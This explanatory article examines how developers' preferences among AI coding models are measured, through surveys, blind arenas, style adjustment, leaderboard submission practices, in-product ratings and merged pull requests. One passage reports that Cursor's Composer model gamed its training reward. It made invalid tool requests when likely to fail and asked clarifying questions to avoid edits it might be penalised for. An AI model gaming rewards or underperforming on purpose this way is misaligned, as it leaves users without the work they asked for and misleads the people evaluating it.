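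Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives a different impression, stating that more respondents want to keep using Anthropic's models than OpenAI's, "though not by much". The two accounts may rest on different measures. Stack Overflow's "desired" figure is the share of people who want to use a technology next year, and its "admired" figure is the share of existing users who want to keep using it. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT models were more desired than Claude Sonnet (51.2% to 33.3%), but Claude Sonnet was more admired (67.5% to 61.2%), so both companies could have claimed to make developers' favourite model. Admired figures tend to favour products with few users, because people who seek out a less familiar model are often those most likely to enjoy it.

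These 2026 figures also group models by company, so nobody can learn from them whether developers would rather have Sonnet or Opus.

A change in a survey's wording can look like a change in opinion. Stack Overflow reported that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output in 2026, up from 31% the year before. In 2025, respondents chose from a scale with degrees of trust and a neutral option, which Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) mentions as a complication for comparing the years. In 2026, they chose between statements. The most popular, chosen by 48%, was that they trusted AI when they could easily verify the output, which a sceptic could have agreed with in either year. The 87% also includes another 16% who trusted AI only for low-risk tasks.

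Other polls measure current use. Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, polled 1,215 verified US professionals, most of them software engineers, on December 16 and 17, 2025, according to a news item on SoylentNews. The American Bazaar reported that 31.7% said they used Claude most at work, 19.6% ChatGPT and 14.2% GitHub Copilot.

In 2026, David Gewirtz of the technology site ZDNET posed a more open question, inviting developers to say whether they used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and why. News Anyway reports that three quarters of the 138 respondents used Claude Code and a little over a third used Codex, with 22% using both. The reasons are more useful than the percentages. The most common reason for choosing Claude Code, given by 14%, was that it could keep track of a large codebase and make consistent changes across many files.

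### Who answers

Gewirtz found respondents through HARO and Qwoted, two services that connect journalists with people willing to be quoted. This method favours people who want publicity, such as founders and consultants. Eighteen of the 138 respondents described themselves as non-engineers, including a urologist and a plumber.

A large sample doesn't make a survey representative. Harvey (2026), in *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll (Here’s Why)*, reported a poll of readers of The Neuron, an AI newsletter, in which 46% of 3,143 votes went to Claude as the tool they used most. The sampling error is less than two percentage points, but that only describes how well the result represents Neuron readers who vote in polls. Stack Overflow's larger survey also has self-selected respondents, who may not represent developers worldwide, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional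 software developers using AI tools* (2026). The definition of a professional also changed, because the 2026 survey stopped asking whether people were developers by profession. Our World in Data instead counted those who said that writing code was a primary part of their job.

A mid-2026 survey by JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools and a coding agent called Junie, suggests that experience affects how developers judge AI. According to @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？*, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions above their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. A survey with many beginners may therefore show more enthusiasm for AI than one with many veterans.

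In the same survey, 39% of professional developers used Claude Code at work and 21% used GitHub Copilot, according to @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた*. Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, surveyed 636 engineering professionals and found 39% for Claude Code and 31% for GitHub Copilot, according to IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now*. The table compares these results with two of the others.

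| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Claude or Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1,215 US professionals | Most-used AI at work | 31.7% | 14.2% |
| JetBrains | Over 15,000 professional developers worldwide | Use at work | 39% | 21% |
| Jellyfish | 636 engineering professionals | Use | 39% | 31% |
| Stack Overflow | Self-selected developers | Use as a coding agent | 66% | 59% |

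Copilot's share ranges from 14% to 59%, so each percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the survey's question and sample. But Claude leads Copilot in all four surveys. That shared result is better evidence of Claude's popularity than any single survey, because each survey's respondents were recruited differently.

### Employers, prices and brands

The Blind poll shows how strongly employers can affect survey answers. Among Google employees, 57.6% named Gemini, Google's own model, as their most-used AI, compared with 11.6% of Amazon employees. Google employees may like Gemini a little more than others do, but preference alone is unlikely to explain a roughly fivefold difference. Employers also decide which tools to pay for, which may see their code, and which work with their internal systems.

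At Amazon, 54% named Claude, but Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The result at Meta is more impressive because 50.7% named Claude and only 8.2% named their own employer's product, Meta AI. At Microsoft, Claude led Copilot by 34.8% to 32.2%. Microsoft's published percentages require at least 115 respondents, and with exactly 115, Claude led by 40 people to 37.

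Large employers also tend to buy from suppliers they already have. In January 2026, 29% of developers worldwide used Copilot at work, but 40% did in companies with more than 5,000 employees, according to an earlier JetBrains survey reported in @IT's *AIコーディングツールの利用率、「GitHub Copilot」一強揺らぐ？* (2026). Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, describes a similar pattern in a survey by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, in which Claude Code was most common at small companies and Copilot at those with more than 10,000 employees. Tessl suggests that this reflects distribution more than technical quality, because Microsoft owns GitHub and several widely used programming tools. Surveys of use at such companies therefore partly measure the preferences of the people who buy the software.

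Price matters more to people who pay for their own tools. In ZDNET's survey, 7% of respondents, or about ten people, preferred Codex mainly because they thought it was better value and had no weekly usage caps. OpenAI's help pages, however, describe both five-hour and weekly limits. These respondents may never have reached them. That would be a sensible reason to choose Codex, but it isn't evidence that Codex writes better code.

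Brands affect preferences as well. Six of ZDNET's respondents chose a tool because they trusted the company behind it. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) summarizes a survey of 7,258 web developers, some of whom objected to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, on moral and political grounds. Such objections can be good reasons to avoid a company, but they don't make its model less capable.

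Novelty can also raise a product's apparent popularity. JetBrains found that only 23% of developers had no plans to try a new AI tool in the next year. With so much experimentation, a question about use in the past year will count many people who tried a product once and gave it up. Satisfaction scores can instead leave these people out. Claude Code's 91% in January came from its users, who probably did not include those who had already quit in frustration.

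### Model or harness?

Questionnaires often don't distinguish models from harnesses. Blind's respondents could choose Claude, which is a family of models, or GitHub Copilot, which lets users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Someone who used Claude inside Copilot could have given either answer. One of ZDNET's respondents, Adam Dalloul, considered Codex "far better" as a harness, citing its stability and how it managed long conversations.

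In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested how much the harness affects results by running seven models on SWE-bench Verified tasks in each of three harnesses: Claude Code, its open-source rival OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model only a command line. They also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, which was important because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On the 45 hardest tasks, an identical rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

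No harness was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode, so using Anthropic's own harness gave it no advantage there. A few combinations did differ. On a larger and easier set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when its response reaches the length limit. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Earlier studies had found gaps of up to 27 points between harnesses, but Liu and Han point out that most of them ran each combination only once, and that some had connected one harness to the test better than another.

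If these results hold more widely, developers who strongly prefer one harness are mostly responding to something other than how many tasks it helps a model solve. The study didn't include Codex, though, and its agents worked without a person to steer them. The study also could not measure whether a harness crashes, gives clear explanations or asks for permission too often, all of which matter to someone who uses it every day.

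Liu and Han found large differences in cost between harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. For Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only about 8% more than the cheapest. A developer could reach a usage cap much sooner in one harness than in another and blame the model.

If an early-access tester tries one hard task on an old and a new model and only the new one succeeds, that is weak evidence that the new model is better, because in the reruns, two runs of the same model in the same harness disagreed half as often as runs of two different models.

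### Tracking change

Questionnaires are more useful for tracking change than for comparing models at one time. If a survey asks the same question of similar people each time, its biases may stay roughly constant even as the answers change. Judging from JetBrains' figures, about 3% of developers used Claude Code at work in spring 2025 and about 12% that September. The share rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% by the middle of the year, while use of Copilot fell from 29% to 21%. These changes are too large to be explained by sampling error in surveys of more than 10,000 people, but the January and mid-year results come from different surveys, which may have reached somewhat different people.

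In a smaller poll in April 2026, before its main survey, Stack Overflow found that 59% of respondents used AI agents, up from 31% in 2025. A benchmark can show that agents have improved at a fixed set of tasks, but not that developers have begun to give them their own work. Questionnaires also include people who pay for the products, while a company's invited testers may not be paying customers. In the survey that Askayo summarizes, Claude was the product developers most often paid for with their own money, which is a stronger sign of preference than selecting it in a questionnaire.

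The reasons for changes in use are harder to identify. In JetBrains' surveys, the share of developers using Codex at work rose from 3% to 16% between January and the middle of 2026, while the share who had heard of it rose from 27% to 65%. In January, about 11% of those who knew of Codex used it at work. If that rate had stayed the same, greater awareness alone would have raised use to about 7%. Use rose further because the rate increased to about 25% by mid-year. Better models may explain that increase, but OpenAI also released a desktop app and changed its pricing during those months, and JetBrains' figures can't be used to separate the effects of these three changes.

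## Blind comparisons of code from two models

Developers' answers to surveys such as JetBrains' reflect a model's app, price and maker's reputation as well as the model itself. A blind comparison removes most of these influences by hiding the models' names. Public platforms called arenas, such as Chatbot Arena, collect blind votes and use them to rank models.

Blind comparisons of code range from judging a few suggested lines in seconds to trying whole websites for several minutes. The rankings largely reflect what voters can notice in that time.

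### Copilot Arena

Chi and colleagues built Copilot Arena as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and published their results in February 2025. As a developer typed, the extension sent the surrounding code to two models and showed their suggested continuations one above the other, in random order. Pressing Tab inserted the upper suggestion and Shift+Tab the lower one, and the extension counted either as a vote. Developers who liked neither kept typing. The extension revealed the models' names only after a vote.

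Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, so votes were rare. Users were less likely to accept either suggestion when the slower model took longer. The researchers therefore changed how they paired the models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07. Users saw both suggestions at the same moment, but delay can still affect which comparisons end in a vote. For example, if long suggestions take more time to write, the votes will underrepresent them.

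Users chose the upper suggestion 86% of the time. They voted a median of seven seconds after the suggestions appeared (six when they chose the upper one, nine when they chose the lower). Chi and colleagues infer from these times that people weren't pressing Tab by reflex. But six seconds is long enough to read the upper suggestion and accept it without looking at the lower one. When Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) reused these votes in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, they kept only votes for the lower suggestion, because some people who chose the upper one might barely have compared the two.

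Random order keeps this habit from favouring any one model, but the habit can still make models look more alike than they are. DeepSeek Coder rated highest, with a Bradley–Terry strength of 0.07, and GPT-4o mini rated lowest, with −0.15. These strengths imply that users would choose DeepSeek Coder's suggestion over GPT-4o mini's only about 55% of the time.

Suppose that 72% of votes went to the upper suggestion without any comparison, and that the other 28% came from careful voters who chose each position equally often. The upper suggestion would then receive the observed 86% of votes. The careless votes would split evenly between the two models, so the careful voters would have to prefer DeepSeek about 70% of the time to bring its overall rate to 55%. Real users don't fall into two such distinct groups, and nobody knows the true figure. Still, a blind preference rate near 50% can come from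 inattentive voters as well as from similar models.

### Votes and benchmark scores

Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with others using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking. It was between −0.15 and 0.10 with three static benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench). Smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, tended to do better on the benchmarks than with users.

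Ten models are too few to conclude that benchmarks barely predict which model developers will like. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.1 across ten models has a 95% interval of about −0.57 to 0.69, and a correlation of 0.62 has one of about −0.02 to 0.90. The intervals overlap so much that the benchmarks could be better than Chatbot Arena at predicting these users' preferences. Five of the ten models were also almost equally strong, so their order was largely due to chance.

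Even if the correlations really are close to zero, developers may still care mostly about correctness, since two rankings can disagree when they measure correctness on different tasks. Chi and colleagues attribute the differences to the kinds of task. Many benchmark problems come from programming contests, but algorithm problems made up only 18% of Copilot Arena's data.

Most tasks in Copilot Arena involved filling a gap in existing code, which models trained for chat often do badly without help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on a test of this skill rose from 56% to 73% when the researchers had it repeat some of the surrounding code and then trimmed the repetition. A model might therefore rank low with users because it handled the format poorly.

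To check this, the researchers ran DeepSeek Coder with its built-in gap-filling and separately with their workaround, and got similar strengths of 0.07 and 0.06. But the interval for the workaround estimate was −0.04 to 0.15, almost as wide as the gap between the best and worst models, so the check is inconclusive.

### Correctness and following instructions

A later study, *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, originally titled *Vibe Checker*), used 31 models to test a different explanation, that benchmarks check whether code works but not whether the model wrote it the way the user asked. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a loop. A function that calls itself instead can pass every test of its output and still not be what the user asked for.

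The researchers assembled 30 instructions that software can check automatically, such as a maximum line length, a limit on the number of branches in a function, or a documentation format. They added five of these to each of about 2,200 problems from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The highest rate of following all five was 47% on the BigCodeBench problems and 41% on the LiveCodeBench problems. Even a model that followed each instruction 86% of the time would follow all five only about 47% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

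The extra instructions also made the models' code fail more tests, although none of the instructions concerned what the code should do. On the BigCodeBench problems, giving all five instructions at once reduced the average success rate by almost 6% of its original level. Giving them one at a time, as people often do in conversation, reduced it by about 9%, but the models then followed more of the instructions. A user who refines code over several messages may therefore get code that is closer to the request but less likely to work. If the user doesn't test the code, their vote will reflect only how closely it matches the request.

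Zhong and colleagues then compared the models' scores with their ratings for coding on Chatbot Arena. A combination of correctness and instruction following matched the ratings better than either alone. On practical programming tasks, as opposed to contest problems, instruction following best distinguished the advanced models. This fits with Anthropic's testers giving better instruction following as one reason they preferred Sonnet 4.6.

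The study compares models' average scores, though, and doesn't examine why people voted as they did. Arena visitors probably rarely ask for a maximum line length. A model that follows such a limit may also be more careful in other ways, and voters may be responding to those.

### Trying the result before voting

Users may need only seven seconds to judge a suggested line, but they need longer to judge a whole program. BigCodeArena, which Zhuo and colleagues launched in February 2025, runs both models' code and shows users the results. Users can click through the websites, play the games and edit the code. In five months the researchers collected more than 14,000 conversations, some from 15 volunteer experts. They based their ranking on 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user had sent at least two messages and the code had run.

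In one session, a user asked for an event-planning app and first tested whether its form would accept a date, a time and a meeting link. The user then called the design very boring and asked for more emojis and brighter colours. A vote at the end of this session would reflect both how well the app worked and how it looked, in unknown proportions.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet close behind. Copilot Arena hadn't included o3-mini or o1-mini, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B were in both arenas and finished in the same order. That is slightly reassuring, although three models would finish in the same order by chance one time in six.

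More recent votes come from Code Arena, where visitors ask two unnamed agents to build the same website. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,858 of these votes from July 2026 and released most of them. The websites included games, simulations, data dashboards and company home pages. Several of the researchers work for Arena, the company that runs both Code Arena and Chatbot Arena.

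| Arena | What voters compared | Date | Votes analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | Suggested continuations, by default up to 20 lines each | Published February 2025 | 11,604 |
| BigCodeArena | Single-file programs and the results of running them | Five months from February 2025 | 4,731 |
| Code Arena | Working websites, typically about 1,540 lines each | July 2026 | 6,858 |

The median Code Arena vote came 188 seconds after the agents finished. This overstates how much care visitors usually take, because the researchers discarded votes that took less than one minute or more than ten. They also discarded ties and any pair in which a website failed to build, so the data can't show how often models fail outright.

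Two typical websites contain about 3,000 lines of code between them. Nobody can review that much in three minutes, so most voters must have judged the sites almost entirely by how they looked and behaved.

Researchers have measured how evidence from running the code affects AI judges, which can assess the same pair of websites with and without it. Given only the code, Gemini 3 Flash chose the same website as the human voter 65.6% of the time. A screenshot of the opening page raised this to 67.6%, and a recording of an AI agent using the site raised it to 69.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed no clear improvement.

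In BigCodeArena, where model judges could also declare a tie, GPT-4o agreed with voters 54.6% of the time without seeing the results of running the code and 63.8% of the time with them. Most other judges improved too, but InternVL3-78B's agreement fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

Running a program is particularly useful for finding faults. Code Arena also collected 412 requirements from people's conversations with agents that were building games for them. If someone complained that a character fell through platforms, the requirement was that the character could stand on them. AI judges that could only read the code identified 63% of the unmet requirements, while judges that could also play the game identified 71%. Both were right about more than 90% of those the games met.

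Those complaints came from sessions with a median length of 51 minutes, including breaks. Someone who votes after three minutes could easily miss the same faults.

The Code Arena data also suggest that first impressions strongly influence votes. Chi and colleagues trained a model to predict votes on games from screen recordings, without seeing the code. It predicted 64.4% of votes correctly from the first frame alone, 67.8% from four frames covering little more than half a second, and 69.3% from the full five seconds. Guessing would give 50%, so the first frame provided about three quarters of the improvement over chance.

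People may be voting mostly on looks, or models that draw a better opening screen may also write better games, which would make an attractive screen a fair sign of quality. The predictions fit both explanations. Even if the second is correct, a company that trains its models to win votes could improve the opening screen without improving the game.

### How far developers agree

Blind votes are easiest to interpret when most developers would make the same choice. Mittal and colleagues asked annotators to judge 30 pairs from each of three kinds of programming task. The annotators' majority agreed with the original user on 25 of the 30 code completions, 21 of the 30 chat answers and 20 of the 30 edits to existing code. With so few examples, the 67% agreement on edits has a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 81%. The original users also knew things about their projects that the annotators didn't,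 so some of the disagreement may be due to missing information rather than different tastes.

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied differences in taste more directly in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. They prepared 2,944 pairs of working Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as the number of comments or how far the code was divided into separate functions. Each pair was rated by three of 73 experts on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

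Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. If each expert had picked one of the six ratings uniformly at random, the average difference would have been 1.94. The experts agreed most on readability, where the average difference was 1.49, and least on commenting, where it was 1.93. One pair consisted of a Fibonacci program with a few comments and the same program with a comment on almost every step. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two preferred the sparse one.

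Mokhova and colleagues chose these pairs because both programs worked and reasonable people could prefer either, so developers should agree more often when one model's code is broken. But as models improve, both programs will probably work in more of the pairs, and taste will decide more of the votes. Conflicting tastes cancel out, so two models could each win 50% of the time even if they differ in a way that matters to every developer. A company could also move the result either way by recruiting developers who like code comments or developers who don't.

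A survey that also recorded voters' coding habits would let a developer look at the preferences of people with similar ones.

AI judges are not an easy solution to the disagreement. Mittal and colleagues tested 13 of them and found that many changed their choice when the two options swapped places. Even with those cases removed, the best judges agreed with developers on only 68% of completions, 67% of chat answers and 56% of edits.

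When choosing between completions, the judges also gave more weight than developers did to whether the code's logic matched the task, and less to whether the code was clear and explicit. In one example, two models completed a function for analysing share prices. The developer chose the version that spelled out the starting case, while five of the eight judges that gave consistent answers chose the more compact one.

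When two suggestions both look correct, developers have to choose between them on other grounds, so their votes don't show that they care little about whether code works. But a company that replaces human voters with an AI judge may get a ranking based on different priorities, and should at least check the judge's choices against those of people doing the same kind of work.

### Adjusting for style

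If voters favour long answers, a model can gain votes by writing more. Style control is a statistical adjustment for this. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the logarithm of A's odds of beating B is a − b:

log odds = a − b + γz

where z is the difference in length between the two answers and γ measures how much that difference influences voters. The organizers estimate γ from all the votes at the same time as the models' strengths, and then rank the models by strength alone. The adjusted ranking is an estimate of how people would vote if the answers were equally long. Organizers can add further terms for formatting, such as the number of headings or lists.

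Chi and colleagues applied this method to Copilot Arena. Their estimate of γ for length was 0.21, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32, so longer suggestions tended to win. One more unit of length on their scale affected a vote about as much as the gap between the best and worst models. Yet adjusting for length hardly changed the ranking, probably because the models' suggestions were similar enough in length for most of the effect to cancel out. A few models in the middle swapped places.

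The researchers also included each model's delay and found that slower models did slightly worse, though the interval of −0.33 to 0.00 reached zero. This is puzzling because both suggestions appeared together, so users couldn't tell which model had kept them waiting. The estimate may be due to chance, or slower models may have had some other fault that users noticed.

Style control can remove real differences in quality. A suggestion that finishes a function is usually longer than one that stops halfway, and developers have good reason to prefer it. Treating all of that preference as length bias underrates models that write complete functions. It is useful to publish both the raw and adjusted rankings, since neither is simply the correct one. If a model leads in only one of them, readers know that its lead depends on how they value length.

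The effect of length also varies with the task. Copilot Arena's users favoured longer completions, but Mittal and colleagues found that developers who asked for code in a chat preferred shorter explanations. Using a single γ for the effect of length would therefore be wrong for both completions and chat.

Some kinds of style, such as the attractiveness of a website or a flattering tone, are also hard to measure because they can't be reduced to a simple count, like the number of words or headings.

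### Choosing which model to submit

Even if an arena hides the models' names from voters, its ranking can be misleading if companies control which scores become public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about two million comparisons of 243 models on Chatbot Arena. They found that the organizers let some companies test several versions of a model privately, withdraw the scores they didn't like, and publish the best. Meta privately tested as many as 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

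Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. Further votes on the chosen version would gradually correct this error.

They would not correct a second effect. If the versions really differ, the company will choose the one arena voters like best, which may not be the one that can do the hardest work. Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the company sold.

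Companies also learn from the arena's data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. The researchers also trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. The experiment shows how much a company could gain by training on the data, but not that any company did so.

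Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller AI company with models on Chatbot Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. They disclosed this, and the number of private tests doesn't depend on their opinion. They say they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models less often than competing models. They credit the organizers with publishing a policy in December 2024 that promised to show models at consistent rates, but report that large differences continued.

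"The Leaderboard Illusion" doesn't object to private testing in itself, because the practice lets companies collect opinions about unfinished models. Its proposals include publishing every score, without letting companies withdraw any, and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

Singh and colleagues studied the general chat arena, but the Code Arena researchers have since shown that training on votes also works for websites. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to score well with a second model that predicts Code Arena votes from recordings of websites in use. According to an automatic judge, its win rate against the original rose by 6.7 percentage points, a gain the researchers estimate is equivalent to more than 50 points on Arena's leaderboard.

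The training did more than game the ranking. The trained model's websites built successfully 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for a version trained with a predictor that used the code instead of recordings. But the predictor that used recordings had no access to the code, so it couldn't reward the model for making a site secure or easy to maintain. A model can rise in this kind of ranking by getting better at what voters see, and readers of the leaderboard can't tell whether the rest also improved.

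### What voters still can't see

Hiding the models' names addresses the suspicion that developers are just voting for a favourite brand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished in the top group in Copilot Arena, so at least some of its appeal at the time did not come from Anthropic's reputation. But its lead over GPT-4o was small. Their strength scores of 0.06 and −0.06 imply that users would choose Claude 53% of the time, though careful voters may have favoured it by more.

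A result for a 2024 model can't show how much of the 59% preference for Sonnet 4.6 would have remained in a blind test. Anthropic could find out by repeating its survey with the model names hidden from half of the testers. If both halves preferred Sonnet 4.6 at about the same rate, brand and novelty would be poor explanations for the preference. Some testers might still recognize a model from its style, so the organizers should ask them afterwards to guess which model they used.

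The results of such a test would still depend on the tasks. BigCodeArena told its models to put every program in a single file that could run on its own, so its votes don't cover changes to a large existing codebase. Code Arena's websites are much bigger, but they are also new projects, built from a visitor's prompt that is typically 68 words long. If an expensive model's main advantage is in making sense of old, complicated software, it has little chance to win votes for that in either arena.

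Even with harder tasks, three minutes is too short to learn whether a website leaks its customers' data or whether another developer will be able to change it next year. People who rate a model after a working session have more time to find such problems, but they usually know which model they used.

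## Ratings, usage and merged work in everyday development

A coding tool that people use every day can collect evidence that an arena can't. Developers use it on their own projects and have to deal with any problems in the code afterward. The company that runs the tool can ask them for ratings and record whether they keep the code and which model they choose next.

### Rating a session

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that people can use through a website. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 36,000 sessions from about 15,000 of its users. Each time the agent finished a piece of work, the site asked the user to rate it from one to five stars. The researchers compared two models at a time for two or three weeks. The site picked one of the two models at random for each new conversation, so users couldn't save their hardest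 tasks for a particular model.

Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 8% higher than OpenAI's GPT-5. The average rating was 4.07 stars, so 8% is roughly a third of a star. Changes to the harness had smaller effects. Showing users the agent's plan, for instance, raised satisfaction by about 3%.

People rated only about 5% of sessions, which left 1,747 to analyse. To get more out of the rest, the researchers trained a program to predict a session's rating from 15 features, such as the mood of the user's messages and whether the session ended with code going to the project's shared copy. They then estimated satisfaction with each model as

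mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. If the program expects unrated sessions to have gone 0.2 stars worse than rated ones, and λ is 0.5, the estimate drops by 0.1 stars. A program that is always too generous does no harm, because its error appears in both averages and cancels out.

Chen and colleagues report that adding predicted ratings narrowed their 95% intervals by almost 40% on average. For Sonnet 4 against 3.7 Sonnet, the interval went from −4% to 12% with ratings alone to 2% to 8% with predictions added, which turned an inconclusive result into a clear one. The reported improvement seems too large. At best, predictions multiply an interval's width by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The program's correlation was 0.29, which should narrow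 an interval by about 4%. A 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. A program can seem that accurate when tested on ratings it was trained on. If that happened here, the true intervals are wider than the published ones.

The predictions also can't correct for who chose to give ratings. The program learned only from users who gave ratings, and they sent noticeably more messages than those who didn't. If quieter users judge models by different standards, the predictions for their sessions will still reflect the talkative users' standards.

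GPT-5 beat Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users rated Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven matching kinds of task. The ratings and benchmarks differed most on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19 points on the benchmark but trailed by 18% in the ratings. GPT-5 had a strong lead on both measures for repairing a project's automated build and test system.

Chen and colleagues describe the overall relationship between the two as weakly negative, giving the correlation as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. But the seven pairs of differences they print have a correlation of about +0.30. With only seven kinds of task, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the relationship could be positive or negative. The finding that GPT-5 led on most of the benchmarks but got lower ratings in the same harness doesn't depend on this correlation.

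It is less clear why users rated GPT-5 lower. Its sessions had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer pushes of code to a shared repository. The researchers think people were giving up. But when they read 20 low-rated sessions, they found users sending extra messages as they struggled with repeated errors, so a short conversation can be a good or bad sign. The researchers also ran GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, and some users may have given it a lower rating because of the wait.

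### Kept code and complaints

Most users never rate a session, but Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, judges changes to its product by what users do with the code. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures. The first is the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's project after a set time. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message. Moving on to another feature counts as satisfaction, and pasting in an error report counts as dissatisfaction. Cursor compares versions of its agent in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users at the same time.

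Jain (2025), in *Improving agent with semantic search*, reported a test in which both groups of users had the same model, but only one group's agent could search code by meaning as well as by exact text. On Cursor's own set of questions about codebases, searching by meaning improved accuracy by an average of 12.5%. In live use, it raised the share of code that users kept by only 0.3%, or 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. Users without it made 2.2% more requests expressing dissatisfaction. Jain says the live effects were smaller because some requests need no search.

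*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports results for an update to Cursor's own model, Composer 1.5. The model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and delays by 10.3%. Cursor made the update by training the model on users' reactions, so it evaluated Composer on much the same signals it had trained the model to improve.

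Composer learned to exploit those signals during training. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Measures like the Keep Rate have a similar weakness, because a model can raise the share of its code that people keep by attempting only easy changes.

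Cursor doesn't say how many users were in these tests, give intervals, or explain whether its percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Developers may also keep code that nobody has read, so kept code isn't necessarily good. Jain (2026) writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company looks for several measures to move together and doesn't rely on any one. Jain also writes that live tests catch changes that an automatic grader scores as correct but that feel worse to a developer.

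Jain also reports that Cursor's private benchmark, built from its own engineers' sessions, matches these live measures more closely than public benchmarks do. On some public benchmarks, Anthropic's small Haiku model matched or beat GPT-5. If Jain is right, some of the conflict between benchmarks and developers' opinions comes from the choice of benchmark.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Finished work is a less subjective measure than a rating. On GitHub, where developers store and share code, they propose changes as pull requests, which become part of a project when someone merges them. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used an unusual event to test whether a stronger model leads to more merged work.

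Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the tier above Opus, on June 9, 2026. Three days later a US export control directive cut off all access, and customers didn't get it back until July 1. Most of the developers who had been using Fable 5 fell back on Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. They hadn't chosen to switch, so their tasks and habits should have stayed much the same.

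Hua identified the model from a line that Claude Code can add to a pull request, and calculated each group's merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Something else might also have changed in June, so comparing the same people's merge rates with and without Fable 5 isn't enough to isolate the model's effect. Difference-in-differences addresses this by subtracting the change among people unaffected by the loss of Fable 5. Suppose Fable 5 users merge 94% of their pull requests with the model and 92% without it. If other developers' merge rate also drops by one percentage point over the same dates, losing Fable 5 accounts for only one of the two points.

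The comparison was between 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua fitted this equation to their pull requests:

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε

Y is 1 if the pull request was merged within seven days and 0 if not. α is the developer's usual merge rate, γ is an adjustment for the day, and ε is random error. P₀, P₁ and P₃ mark pull requests that the 297 developers opened before the release, in the first three days, and after access returned. Each β is the difference in merge rate between that period and the suspension, after subtracting changes that affected everyone. The effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃.

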